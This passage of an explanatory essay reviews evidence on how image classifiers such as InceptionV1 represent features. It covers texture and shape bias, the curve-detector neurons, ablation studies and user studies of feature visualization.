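| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches, and every layer can exchange information between any two of them. CLIP trains its networks to match images with captions.

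The row for the ResNet-50 with basic training is the most relevant to InceptionV1, since both are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet without the newer methods. This ResNet-50 kept four-fifths of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, but just over a quarter when the image was cut into small pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

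The comparison isn't quite even, however. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, so a network that depended equally on both would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet, which could disturb even a network that doesn't use shape. But when they suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour, so unequal suppression probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

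In an image 224 pixels wide, a 6×6 grid gives pieces about 37 pixels wide, and a 3×3 grid gives pieces of about 75. ResNet-50 therefore seems to rely on structures that often don't fit into 37 pixels but mostly fit into 75. These could well be the motifs and object parts of the usual hierarchy, such as curves, eyes and snouts. The result supports the idea that networks combine edges into parts. It gives much less support to the idea that they then recognise an object by how its parts are arranged, because accuracy stays fairly high after shuffling the larger pieces.

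Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the original test. Many of its images are difficult to recognise by either shape or texture. When 88 people identified the shapes and textures, their chance-corrected agreement on the textures was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. The shape-bias ratio also does not measure how often a network recognises anything. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

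Measured shape bias also depends on which labels are allowed as answers. Kim and colleagues report that when all of ImageNet's labels are allowed, convolutional networks identify on average 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the cue-conflict images. With a restricted set of labels, the same networks identify 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures in the same images. Applying the shape-bias formula to these averages gives 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set.

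Their replacement test uses 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape (such as clocks) and ten that people recognise mainly by texture (such as strawberries). Each image contains only one of the two cues. If the correct label is in place $r_i$ on the network's ranked list for image $i$, the image contributes $1/r_i$, and the average over a set of $N$ images gives the network's sensitivity to that cue:

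$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. A baseline ResNet-50 scored 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the old test.

The 0.49 doesn't directly contradict the 0.77, because the newer test measures what a network can recognise from a single cue, while the older one measures which cue determines its answer when both are present. Kim and colleagues also selected categories in which the relevant cue is especially distinctive, so the balance might shift with other categories. But the newer test shows that an ordinary ResNet-50 can recognise shapes with the texture removed, which the strong version of the texture hypothesis would not predict. The largest models tested, from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, leaned towards shape, but that result is relevant to current vision models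 and provides little evidence about InceptionV1.

### Recognising an arrangement of parts

Neither result settles whether networks use the arrangement of parts across a whole object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator produces both pictures together, refining the shared pieces until each arrangement looks like its intended animal. A network that only counts local features could tell the two pictures apart only by what it picks up where the pieces meet.

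A network's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would score about 1.2%. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that features along the seams aren't enough to classify the pictures. ResNet-50 scored 16.67%. A vision transformer with ordinary supervised training scored 23.61%, but SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images and captions, scored 77.78% with almost the same ImageNet accuracy.

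The scores look low because a network must classify both pictures correctly. A network that classified each picture correctly 41% of the time, independently, would score about 17%. The pictures are also generated paintings on a grey background, unlike ordinary photographs, so some of ResNet-50's errors may be unrelated to arrangement. ResNet-50 still did much better than the BagNets, so it seems to use some information about arrangement, but far less than the best models do.

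Doshi and colleagues also found that training on stylized images, which greatly raises shape bias, had little or no effect on the configural score. So when Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%, the network may have learned to rely on local contours instead of texture without getting much better at recognising whole shapes.

Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activations for pairs of pictures at every layer, which the original texture experiments did not do. In EVA-CLIP, one of the best-scoring models, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar activations in early layers, but pictures of the same category had more similar activations in later layers. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces stayed the most similar all the way to the final layer. This is the best evidence here that an ordinary convolutional network doesn't move from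 parts to wholes. It doesn't rule out individual neurons that do, because the comparison covers a whole layer at once, and a few dozen neurons sensitive to how the pieces are arranged would barely change the average among hundreds that aren't.

### Contours without feedback

One possible explanation for weak shape recognition is that these networks can't build outlines. Researchers have traditionally assumed that joining short edges into a continuous contour requires feedback connections like those within and between the brain's visual areas. Feedforward networks like AlexNet and InceptionV1 lack these connections, so information passes only from earlier layers to later ones.

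*AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* (John, 2025), written for Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes how Fenil Doshi, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez tested this assumption with AlexNet. The task was to connect small patches, each with its own line orientation, into an outline. The feedforward models failed at first, as the researchers had expected, but did much better under two conditions.

One condition was that receptive fields grow gradually from layer to layer, as they do in AlexNet. The researchers built "pinhole" versions with restricted receptive fields, followed by layers that covered the entire image. These versions could also access the whole contour but performed much worse. The other condition was training on contours that bend gradually, by about 20 degrees. Models trained on these also handled a wide range of other curvatures, while models trained on different curvatures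 generalised less well. According to Doshi, a bend of about 20 degrees is the most likely to occur in natural images and the one people detect best.

The pinhole comparison favours the hierarchical account because it suggests that building a contour in stages works better than collecting small pieces and combining them all at the end. But the models needed special training, so the experiment shows what a feedforward network can learn, not what AlexNet or InceptionV1 learns from ImageNet. Training only to label photographs may never require a network to join up a long contour.

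### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made a more radical argument in *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features*. They proposed that the tiny changes in adversarial images contain patterns that help to predict labels in ordinary photographs. Unlike local shape, these patterns are imperceptible to people. Many researchers had previously treated the errors that adversarial examples cause as a malfunction.

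"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a test of whether a network can learn from patterns that mean nothing to people. The researchers altered photographs slightly so that an existing classifier mislabelled them, then stored them with the wrong labels. A photograph might be labelled "cat", for example, though a person would still clearly see a dog. A new network trained from scratch on these images classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs well above chance. In a stricter version, each class always received the label of one particular other class, so a network that learned from the visible objects would have got ordinary photographs systematically wrong. The new network still learned to classify them.

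Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features. They defined a feature as Olah and colleagues did. A feature is useful if its value correlates with the correct label, and it is non-robust if a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. The two groups disagree about how much of what a network computes is meaningful to people.

The experiment shows that a network can learn a fair amount about the labels from imperceptible patterns alone. It also shows that normally trained networks are sensitive to these patterns, because the alterations came from attacking such a network. It doesn't show that the patterns account for most of a network's accuracy on ordinary images, where visible features are also available, or that separate neurons detect the invisible and visible patterns.

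It may be more likely that the same neuron responds both to meaningful features and to patterns without meaning. A neuron could respond reliably to snouts in photographs and also have thousands of small weights that let a carefully designed pattern of noise activate it. The noisy images that plain feature visualization produces are consistent with this. "Snout detector" would then describe the neuron's behaviour well on most photographs but poorly across all possible images. This weakens describability without refuting it. The problem is more serious for coverage, since the small weights that a traced circuit leaves out may be the ones that make the neuron respond to these patterns.

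### Whether single neurons matter

The remaining objections are about whether a neuron that looks meaningful is special, or whether the network needs it, not about textures or noise.

In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues saw no difference between individual units and random combinations of them, judging by the images that produced the strongest responses. If a layer gives similar activations to similar images, the images that score highest along almost any direction will probably have something in common. A coherent set of top images is therefore weak evidence that a neuron detects what those images share. This is a sound objection to relying on dataset examples alone. The claim that neurons are no better than random directions has held up less well, since Bau and colleagues later found that rotating a layer of AlexNet removed most of its matches with labelled concepts.

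Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was, meaning how much more strongly it responded to the class that activated it most than to the others. They then removed units, a method called ablation, to see how much performance fell. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance, since removing a unit that was clearly selective for one class generally did no more damage than removing one that was hard to interpret. Networks that had memorised random labels also depended more on single units than networks that had learned something general.

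This is evidence against assuming that the network relies most on the neat-looking neurons. However, class selectivity is a narrow measure of meaning. A curve detector responds to cups, wheels and snakes, so it would have low selectivity even if it detected curves perfectly. Overall accuracy is also a crude measure of a neuron's importance on ImageNet. Each of the 1,000 classes makes up 0.1% of a balanced test set, so if removing a neuron made the network fail on every image of one class but didn't affect the others, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. And if several neurons detect similar things, the network can lose one of them without much harm.

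An ablation is more informative when the description of the neuron predicts which images the network will misclassify. Olah reports in his slides that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks from InceptionV1 causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. We would expect this specific damage if the description of the neuron were correct. But the slides give one example and no error rates, so we can't conclude that most ablations would have such predictable effects.

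*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) raised a related doubt about a well-known neuron in a language model. OpenAI researchers had trained the model to predict the next character in product reviews, and reported that one neuron tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest removed this "sentiment neuron" and found that a classifier using the remaining neurons detected sentiment about as well as before. A set of randomly chosen neurons could also outperform the sentiment neuron alone.

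The sentiment neuron carried the information its name suggests, but so did many other neurons together. A text model is so different from InceptionV1 that this result is only weak evidence about how InceptionV1 represents dogs and cars. But it shows that a neuron's response to X isn't enough to establish that this neuron is where the network represents X, since the same information may be spread across the rest of the layer. This is a bigger problem for the front page's claim about "each neuron" than for the claim in *Zoom In* about directions.

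## Does a neuron detect what it appears to detect? The curve detectors

It makes sense to check whether a neuron's name fits its behaviour before asking whether the network needs the neuron. The Circuits group did this most thoroughly for ten apparent curve detectors in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1.

### Why curves

Nearly everyone accepts that image classifiers contain edge detectors, but many researchers doubt that they contain detectors for ears, cars or faces. Olah and colleagues chose curve detectors as an example because they fall between these two cases. Accepting curve detectors is a small step for someone who already accepts edge detectors. If that person still doubts them, the two sides can at least find out exactly where they disagree.

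Curves are also convenient to test. Anyone can draw a curve with a chosen orientation, radius and colour, which is much harder to do with a dog's ear. A neuron in mixed3b is close enough to the input that people can follow its connections back to the pixels. But detecting curves across natural images isn't trivial, and the group considers it arguably unsolved in classical computer vision. InceptionV1's training didn't reward it for finding curves, because the labels only name objects.

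The ten neurons respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Other neurons respond to circles, spirals or S-shapes, and the researchers don't count these as curve detectors even though they rely on curves.

### Four claims about ten neurons

"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, and the group separated four of them:

- Causality: the curve itself makes the neuron respond, and not something that tends to accompany curves.
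- Generality: the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and regardless of colour, brightness and texture.
- Purity: the neuron has no second meaningful function. Weak responses to edges and angles don't count against this if they follow from the way it detects curves.
- Family: the ten neurons together cover all orientations.

A neuron can satisfy one claim and fail another. A clock detector would respond to images full of curves, but the curves alone wouldn't cause the response. A neuron that responded to both curves and fur could satisfy every claim except purity. Purity is the hardest to establish because it requires ruling out everything else the neuron might respond to. Olah and colleagues concede that their evidence doesn't fully exclude another kind of stimulus that is rare or activates the neuron more weakly.

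### Visualizations, photographs and hand labels

Feature visualization produces curves for all of these neurons, even with the penalty that pushes the images to differ from each other, which had undermined the first reading of neuron 143 in mixed4a. The result supports causality. It also gives some support to purity, since if a neuron responded just as strongly to something else, some of its images should have shown that instead. But the method only finds what a neuron responds to most strongly, so it would miss something completely different that the neuron could respond to weakly.

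The images also contain small lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, which the word "curve" doesn't describe. The neurons respond slightly more when these lines are present. The group offers several explanations, including wheel spokes and clock markings, fur detection, and a side effect of how the network builds the detectors, but doesn't favour any of them.

To study weaker responses, the group measured the activation of one neuron, 3b:379, on ImageNet images. Its pre-activation averages about −200, so the ReLU usually sets it to zero, and the neuron fires in only 11% of cases. When it fires, the response is usually weak, and the frequency of responses falls exponentially as their strength increases.

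Images sampled at random from each level of activation change gradually from one level to the next. The strongest responses come from curves like those in the visualizations. Weak responses come from curves that are too flat, turned slightly the wrong way or otherwise imperfect. Activations around zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

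Many of the images that produce the strongest responses show clocks, so the photographs alone can't rule out a clock detector. The group looked at which activations in the previous layer had contributed to the response. Because the pre-activation is a weighted sum, this only requires multiplying each earlier activation by its weight. The group then generated a picture of the contributing features for each photograph, and these pictures highlighted the curved lines.

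Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the neuron. He labelled an image a curve if it had an arc at roughly the right orientation across most of its width, and an imperfect curve if the arc had at least one significant defect. The other two labels were for curves at the wrong orientation and images without a curve. When the group compared the labels with the activations, the images that activated the neuron strongly were overwhelmingly curves. But many images that activated it more weakly were labelled neither curves nor imperfect curves.

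The group attributes many of these to labelling errors. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata started seeing afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The pictures of contributing features showed subtle curves in many of the images he had labelled as unrelated. The group suggested that 3b:379 might be better than a person at finding curves.

That may be right, but the evidence is partly circular. The neuron's main inputs are earlier curve and line detectors, so a picture of whatever contributed to its activation tends to contain curves and lines even if the neuron was responding to noise. The evidence would be more convincing if several other people searched the original images for faint curves without knowing which ones had activated the neuron.

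### How much do the rare strong responses count?

Strong responses to clear curves are too rare to see on an ordinary histogram of the neuron's activations. Most of the images that Cammarata labelled as curves produced weak responses or none. The neuron looks like a poor curve detector when measured by the number of cases.

The group argued that counting cases is the wrong measure, because a response of 500 affects later layers more than a response of 5. It therefore weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's expected value, meaning the activation multiplied by how often it occurs. If $p(a)$ is the share of cases with activation $a$, and $q(a)$ is the share of those cases that are curves or imperfect curves, the share of the neuron's output that comes from curves is

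$$\frac{\sum_a a\,p(a)\,q(a)}{\sum_a a\,p(a)}$$

For 3b:379 this came to 55%. The example below shows how the weighting works on 1,000 image crops, using invented numbers chosen to give about the same result.

| Activation | Crops | Of these, curves or imperfect curves | Activation × crops | Part from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 80 | 16 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 200 | 25 | 15 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
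| 500 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 81 | 11,500 | 6,300 |

This neuron fires on 110 crops, and only 36 of them (33%) contain curves. Three-quarters of all curves produce either no response or the weakest response. But curves account for 6,300 of the 11,500 units of the neuron's output, or 55%.

The weighting is reasonable as a first approximation, because later neurons multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, but other choices are reasonable too. The group calls it conservative, since some later steps, such as max pooling, pass on only the largest value. If each activation in the table counted by its square, which gives strong responses still more weight, the curves' share would rise to 77%. That share is therefore 33%, 55% or 77%, depending on the weighting. Choosing between these figures would require knowing what later layers do with the weak activations.

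Curves account for 55% of the neuron's output, although clear curves are rare in photographs. This is good evidence that detecting curves is the neuron's main function, but weak evidence that it detects only curves. The other 45% could be labelling errors and noise, as the group believes, or could include a second function that nobody has recognised.

Removing a neuron and seeing which images the network then handles differently also shows how much weak responses matter. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, did this for every channel of ResNet-50. For each image, they combined the change in accuracy with the change in the loss (the error score that training minimises), then calculated what share of the total change came from the images that had activated the channel most. The top 0.2% of images accounted for only 1.5% of the total, and the top 10% for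 31%. In the early layers, the top 10% accounted for 12% to 17%, barely more than the 10% expected if every image mattered equally.

This is a problem for anyone who labels a neuron from its top images alone. It is less of a problem for the claim about curves, because Oikarinen and Weng ranked whole images by a channel's average activation, and almost every photograph contains a curve somewhere. Even a perfect curve detector would matter a little for nearly every image. They also added up the size of the changes regardless of direction, so small random disturbances count towards the total.

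Their results do include a clear case of an impurity that top images don't show. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. The hand labels for 3b:379 were meant to catch this kind of impurity, and they did not reveal a second category as coherent as the dogs.

### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

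Photographs aren't labeled with the orientation and radius of their curves, so the group also controlled these directly. In one experiment, it took photographs that activated a curve neuron, rotated them step by step, and recorded the responses of the whole family. As one neuron's response fell, that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. Each neuron's activation, plotted against the angle, forms a bump around its preferred orientation.

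This is strong evidence that the neurons detect the same feature at different angles. A texture such as fur might also activate one neuron, but there would be no obvious reason for a rotated patch of it to activate the next neuron in the sequence. But the experiment used natural images, so whatever accompanies curves in photographs rotated with them.

Drawn curves avoid that problem. The group generated simple images of curves with different orientations and curvatures, and some of them activated 3b:379 more strongly than almost any photograph would. Responses reached 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on ImageNet. The drawings contained no clocks, wheels or cups, so the neuron can respond strongly without them. It also responded to filled shapes and to different colours. This experiment is probably the best evidence for both causality and generality.

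The group then tested whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the neuron. A straight edge, which is a curve with an infinite radius, activated it only partially and in a narrow range of orientations. Angles activated it when one of their two sides lined up with the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to the curve's shape. When the group rounded off the corner in steps, the maximum response increased with each step. A neuron that detected only edges or corners would not respond this way.

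The family of ten neurons does not quite cover the full range of orientations by itself. Plotting their responses around a circle shows two large gaps near the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help fill these gaps. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the same kind of plot to check curve-detecting features in a different type of network.

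Tests with drawn curves can also mislead. In the next layer, 4a:406 responds to upward-facing curves, but also to curves at two other angles that make little sense for a curve detector. Its responses to photographs suggest that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. These look like tilted circles, which contain curves, so calling the neuron a curve detector based on the synthetic test alone would have been only partly right. The group considers the choice between naming an abstract shape and naming an object a matter of judgement here. This complicates the composition hypothesis, because whether the features have become more abstract between the two layers depends on which name someone chooses.

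### Tiny changes with large effects

The region of the map where the neuron responded to drawn curves was roughly triangular, because tighter curves contain a wider range of orientations, but it broke up into thin wisps. A barely perceptible difference in orientation or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations. The group called the curve detectors fragile and found the same problem as early as the second layer, conv2d1.

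The group varied only two properties and still found these jumps. An image has many thousands of pixels, so other changes would probably cause much worse ones. This fits the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that networks are sensitive to patterns people can't see. Here, that sensitivity appears in a neuron whose normal behaviour people understand unusually well.

"Curve detector" still fits as a description despite the fragility, since the broad pattern of responses follows orientation and curvature. Someone who knows that 3b:379 detects curves can predict that it will usually respond more to one group of curves than to another, but the fragility keeps them from reliably predicting its response to a particular curve, even one at the preferred orientation. The fragility also makes highly optimized images harder to interpret, because optimization is very good at finding the small changes that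 have large effects.

### Can people predict a neuron's response?

The evidence for curve neurons came from people who knew those neurons well. Researchers based mainly in Tübingen asked whether feature visualizations help people predict what neurons do in general. Because visualizations are meant to isolate causes, the researchers expected photographs to be only a simple baseline.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on channels across InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that minimally activated it, then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel. The example images were either feature visualizations or photographs. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with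 photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 72% with visualizations and 91% with photographs, a wider gap than in the first. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople. Participants did only slightly better on channels that the creators of the visualization method had picked as especially interpretable than on random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so selective presentation doesn't seem to be the main problem.

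These results show that visualizations contain useful information but that photographs contain more, at least for this task. The task favours photographs, though, because the new images are photographs too. Suppose a channel detects arcs and its strongest photographs show clocks. A participant who sees nine clocks and picks the new image with a clock will be right, even if they don't realise that the arc mattered. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to explain how networks respond to natural images. That is a fair answer if the aim is prediction, but it doesn't settle which method is better at identifying causes.

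Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether visualizations help people identify what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, covering a 90-by-90-pixel square in one where this reduced the activation most and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more strongly. If visualizations isolate the cause, people who have seen them should know which part of the photograph matters.

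| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs with one clear patch, or a mixture of photographs and visualizations | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Visualizations helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. A participant who always chose the copy in which the main object was more visible would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only slightly higher than the other participants, so a lack of effort or expertise doesn't explain the low scores. The result for mixtures of visualizations and photographs also matters, because defenders of visualizations usually recommend combining the two.

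This counts against the general claim that visualizations give people causal understanding, but it is weak evidence about the curve neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues took their channels from the 3×3 and pooling branches, while the curve neurons of mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch. A square 90 pixels wide would also cover nearly everything that a mixed3b neuron can respond to at one position, so the test could not separate the effect of a curve from the effect of its surroundings.

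Both studies also averaged each channel over the whole image, so many weak responses can outweigh one strong one. Mixed3b has 784 positions. If a curve neuron has an activation of 500 at one position in one image and zero elsewhere, its average is about 0.6. If it has an activation of 50 at 78 positions in another image and zero elsewhere, its average is about 5. The second image ranks higher even though only the first contains a clear curve. A participant who understands how the neuron responds at single positions could therefore choose the wrong image.

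### Beyond the most extreme images

The earlier tests used photographs from the extreme ends of each channel's range, which made the choice as easy as possible. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks. They then made it harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version trained on images and captions, by having participants compare less extreme photographs, from around the 1st and 99th percentiles of activation.

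Performance dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell close to chance when they were visualizations. The responses tested were still strong, since an image at the 99th percentile activates a unit more than nearly all others do. The researchers also checked whether each unit's activations formed separate clusters, which would have made the harder task unfair, and found a single smooth distribution. People who have seen the top images apparently know much less about a typical unit than the easy test suggests.

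The harder test didn't include InceptionV1, and 3b:379 may well do better on it than a typical unit. Its weaker responses still come mostly from imperfect curves, at least until they become very weak. But this is known only because the group examined the neuron's full range of responses, and it did not study most of the network in the same detail.

Photographs were more helpful than visualizations in every network where Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Visualizations of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary version. This would make sense if visualizations are unhelpful partly because networks are fragile, since optimization would find fewer misleading patterns in a robust network.

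Averages can also hide large differences between neurons. Testing every unit of InceptionV1 with people would cost around $25,000, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, built a program to replace the human participants. It measures how visually similar the two new photographs are to the examples, and from that calculates the probability of choosing correctly. Its scores for individual units correlated with people's scores at 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows.

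The program predicted average scores of 0.99 for the 42 easiest untested units of InceptionV1 and 0.63 for the 42 hardest. People then took the test on these units and scored close to the predictions. So the network contains some neurons whose top images are almost perfectly consistent and others whose top images barely help. Curve detectors could belong to the first group, in which case we couldn't learn much about the second group from them.

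The program matches images that look alike without identifying what a neuron detects, and its success also suggests that people may solve the task the same way. If matching is enough to reproduce human scores, a person can score well without identifying the feature that causes the response.

### Visualizations that mislead

A more basic objection is that a visualization might have nothing to do with how a neuron responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that this is possible by altering InceptionV1. In one example, they started with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They added a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization. A new unit $A$ then combines the three in a way that amounts to

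$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E))$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ responds to feathers. During feature visualization $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and the result is a picture of a doughnut. The researchers applied this to every unit in the last layer and could make the visualizations show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. Top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

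Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this circuit, since it doesn't reward a network for distinguishing photographs from optimized noise. The example matters most for auditing, where a company might want to hide what its network does. For InceptionV1, it proves only that a visualization can completely misrepresent a neuron's normal behaviour.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested the unaltered network. In each layer, they compared the activations for a visualization of a class, such as "cat", with the activations for photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 means the two are as similar as the activations for different photographs of the same class, and 0 means they are only as similar as those for photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to zero through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

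So the network processes a class visualization differently from a photograph on the way to the final layer. This is a serious problem for using such images to explain how the network recognises cats. The problem applies less to curve detectors, because the test covered only visualizations of the last layer, which pass through the entire network, whereas a curve neuron in mixed3b has just four layers before it. In the early layers, two photographs of cats may also be barely more similar than photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, which would make the scale hard to interpret there.

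The same paper contains a mathematical argument. Suppose that a visualization method gives someone the inputs with the highest and lowest activation of a function $f$, and the two activation values. Call this information $\Phi(f)$, and let $D$ be any rule for predicting the rest of the function from it. For neural networks in general, and for several narrower classes of function, there is always another function $f'$ in the class with the same $\Phi$ for which

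$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f'))\rVert_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The left side is the largest prediction error over all possible inputs. Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation, without looking at the images, would guarantee an error no larger than the right side. Knowing the extremes therefore guarantees nothing about the rest of the function.

The proof is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that visualizations are usually misleading. By its standard, a prediction rule fails even if it is right for every photograph and badly wrong for only one strange pattern of pixels. Researchers who study 3b:379 also have its weights and its responses to thousands of other images, which exclude most of the alternative functions. The proof does show that a visualization isn't sufficient evidence by itself, but relying on one alone was never the Circuits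 group's stated method. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and combining them with photographs, as Olah and his co-authors had also advised.

### Newer methods of visualization

Some researchers have responded by changing the method. *VITAL* (2025) optimizes an image until its activations in intermediate layers have a distribution similar to that of real images, such as the photographs that activate a neuron most, instead of making the neuron's activation as high as possible. This discourages repeated patterns, which raise activations without resembling anything real.

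Matching reference images may bring back the ambiguity of photographs. If the reference images for a curve neuron are mostly clocks, an image that matches their activations will probably look like a clock. *VITAL* gives more weight to features relevant to the neuron to avoid this, but the result depends on how well it measures relevance.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticises both older approaches. Hand-designed rules for keeping images natural may introduce their own biases, and methods that use a text-guided image generator lose information because a prompt can't capture everything in an image. This loss could be severe for curve neurons, since a phrase such as "a curve" leaves out most of what distinguishes the ten neurons from each other. The paper proposes EnergyDPS, a method meant to avoid the loss.

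Researchers also disagree about which image to show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, the image with the highest predicted activation was not the one that looked most like a face. The paper recommends running the optimization several times and choosing representative images by inspection. This would produce clearer pictures, but it would also let researchers pick the ones that match what they already believe. It would be safer to show all the results, including the unclear ones.

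### Close study and quick labels

The Circuits researchers don't seem to have published a direct reply to the user studies, but their work on curves contains the main defence. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for curve detectors, and only one relied on visualization. Others used photographs, rotated images and drawn curves, and three used the weights, including a hand-written version of the neurons. These methods have different weaknesses, so it would be surprising if they all pointed to curves by mistake. For the ten neurons in mixed3b, this defence seems convincing on causality and most aspects of generality, but the evidence for purity depends heavily on one person's labels.

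The defence is much weaker for neurons that nobody has studied so closely. The group expected the curve family to take a week but spent months on it. It argued that this much effort usually isn't necessary, because visualizations and dataset examples together reveal a neuron's main function at a glance. But the user studies tested roughly this kind of glance at a few extreme images, and their participants learned little more than how to recognise other extreme images. A neuron named this way may well respond to what its name suggests, but it might also have a second function at lower activations, like the ResNet-50 neuron that responds to skiing and dogs.

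## Do the weights show features being built from earlier ones? The first five layers

Three of the seven arguments for the curve detectors are about weights. These three matter beyond those ten neurons because only the weights can show whether a network builds its features from earlier ones.

The Circuits group examined weights mainly in the first five layers of InceptionV1 (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b), which it called early vision. Researchers had often displayed the weights of a network's first layer, which connect directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels and so make sense as small pictures. They had rarely looked at weights in later layers, where a weight of 0.3 from neuron 89 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what neuron 89 detects.

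### Tracing a neuron

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare a trained network to a compiled computer program. Anyone who wants to follow the instructions must first work out what each stored value represents. The group's procedure for a single neuron goes roughly like this:

1. Pick a neuron.
2. Rank the neurons in the layer before by the size of their weights to it.
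3. Name the highest-ranked ones, usually with a feature visualization.
4. For each of them, see at which positions the weights are positive (excitation) and at which they are negative (inhibition).
5. Find the neurons in the next layer with the largest weights from the chosen neuron, and check whether they use it as its name suggests.

The ranking is necessary because there are so many weights. A neuron with a 5×5 window in mixed3b receives input from 256 channels, with 25 weights for each, or 6,400 in total. The group ranks the channels by their L2 norm. If $w_{ji}(u,v)$ is the weight from earlier neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ at offset $(u,v)$, the norm is

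$$\lVert w_{ji}\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{(u,v)} w_{ji}(u,v)^2}$$

Squaring stops positive and negative weights from cancelling. Suppose one earlier neuron has four weights of 0.4 on the left of the window and four of −0.4 on the right. The weights add up to zero, but their norm is 1.13. A second neuron with a single weight of 0.8 has a norm of 0.8 and ranks lower. This ranking seems right because the first neuron has a strong influence that depends on where it is active.

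But the norm doesn't reflect how active the earlier neurons usually are. An input with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 10 adds 5 to the later neuron's sum, while an input with a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 100 adds 10. Ranking inputs by norm can therefore miss important ones. For 3b:379, the group also multiplied the weights by the activations on particular photographs, which avoids this problem.

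We can check the name "curve detector" by looking at which neurons these detectors feed into. They have large weights to neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as we would expect. If they had fed mainly into neurons for flat patches of colour, the name would look doubtful.

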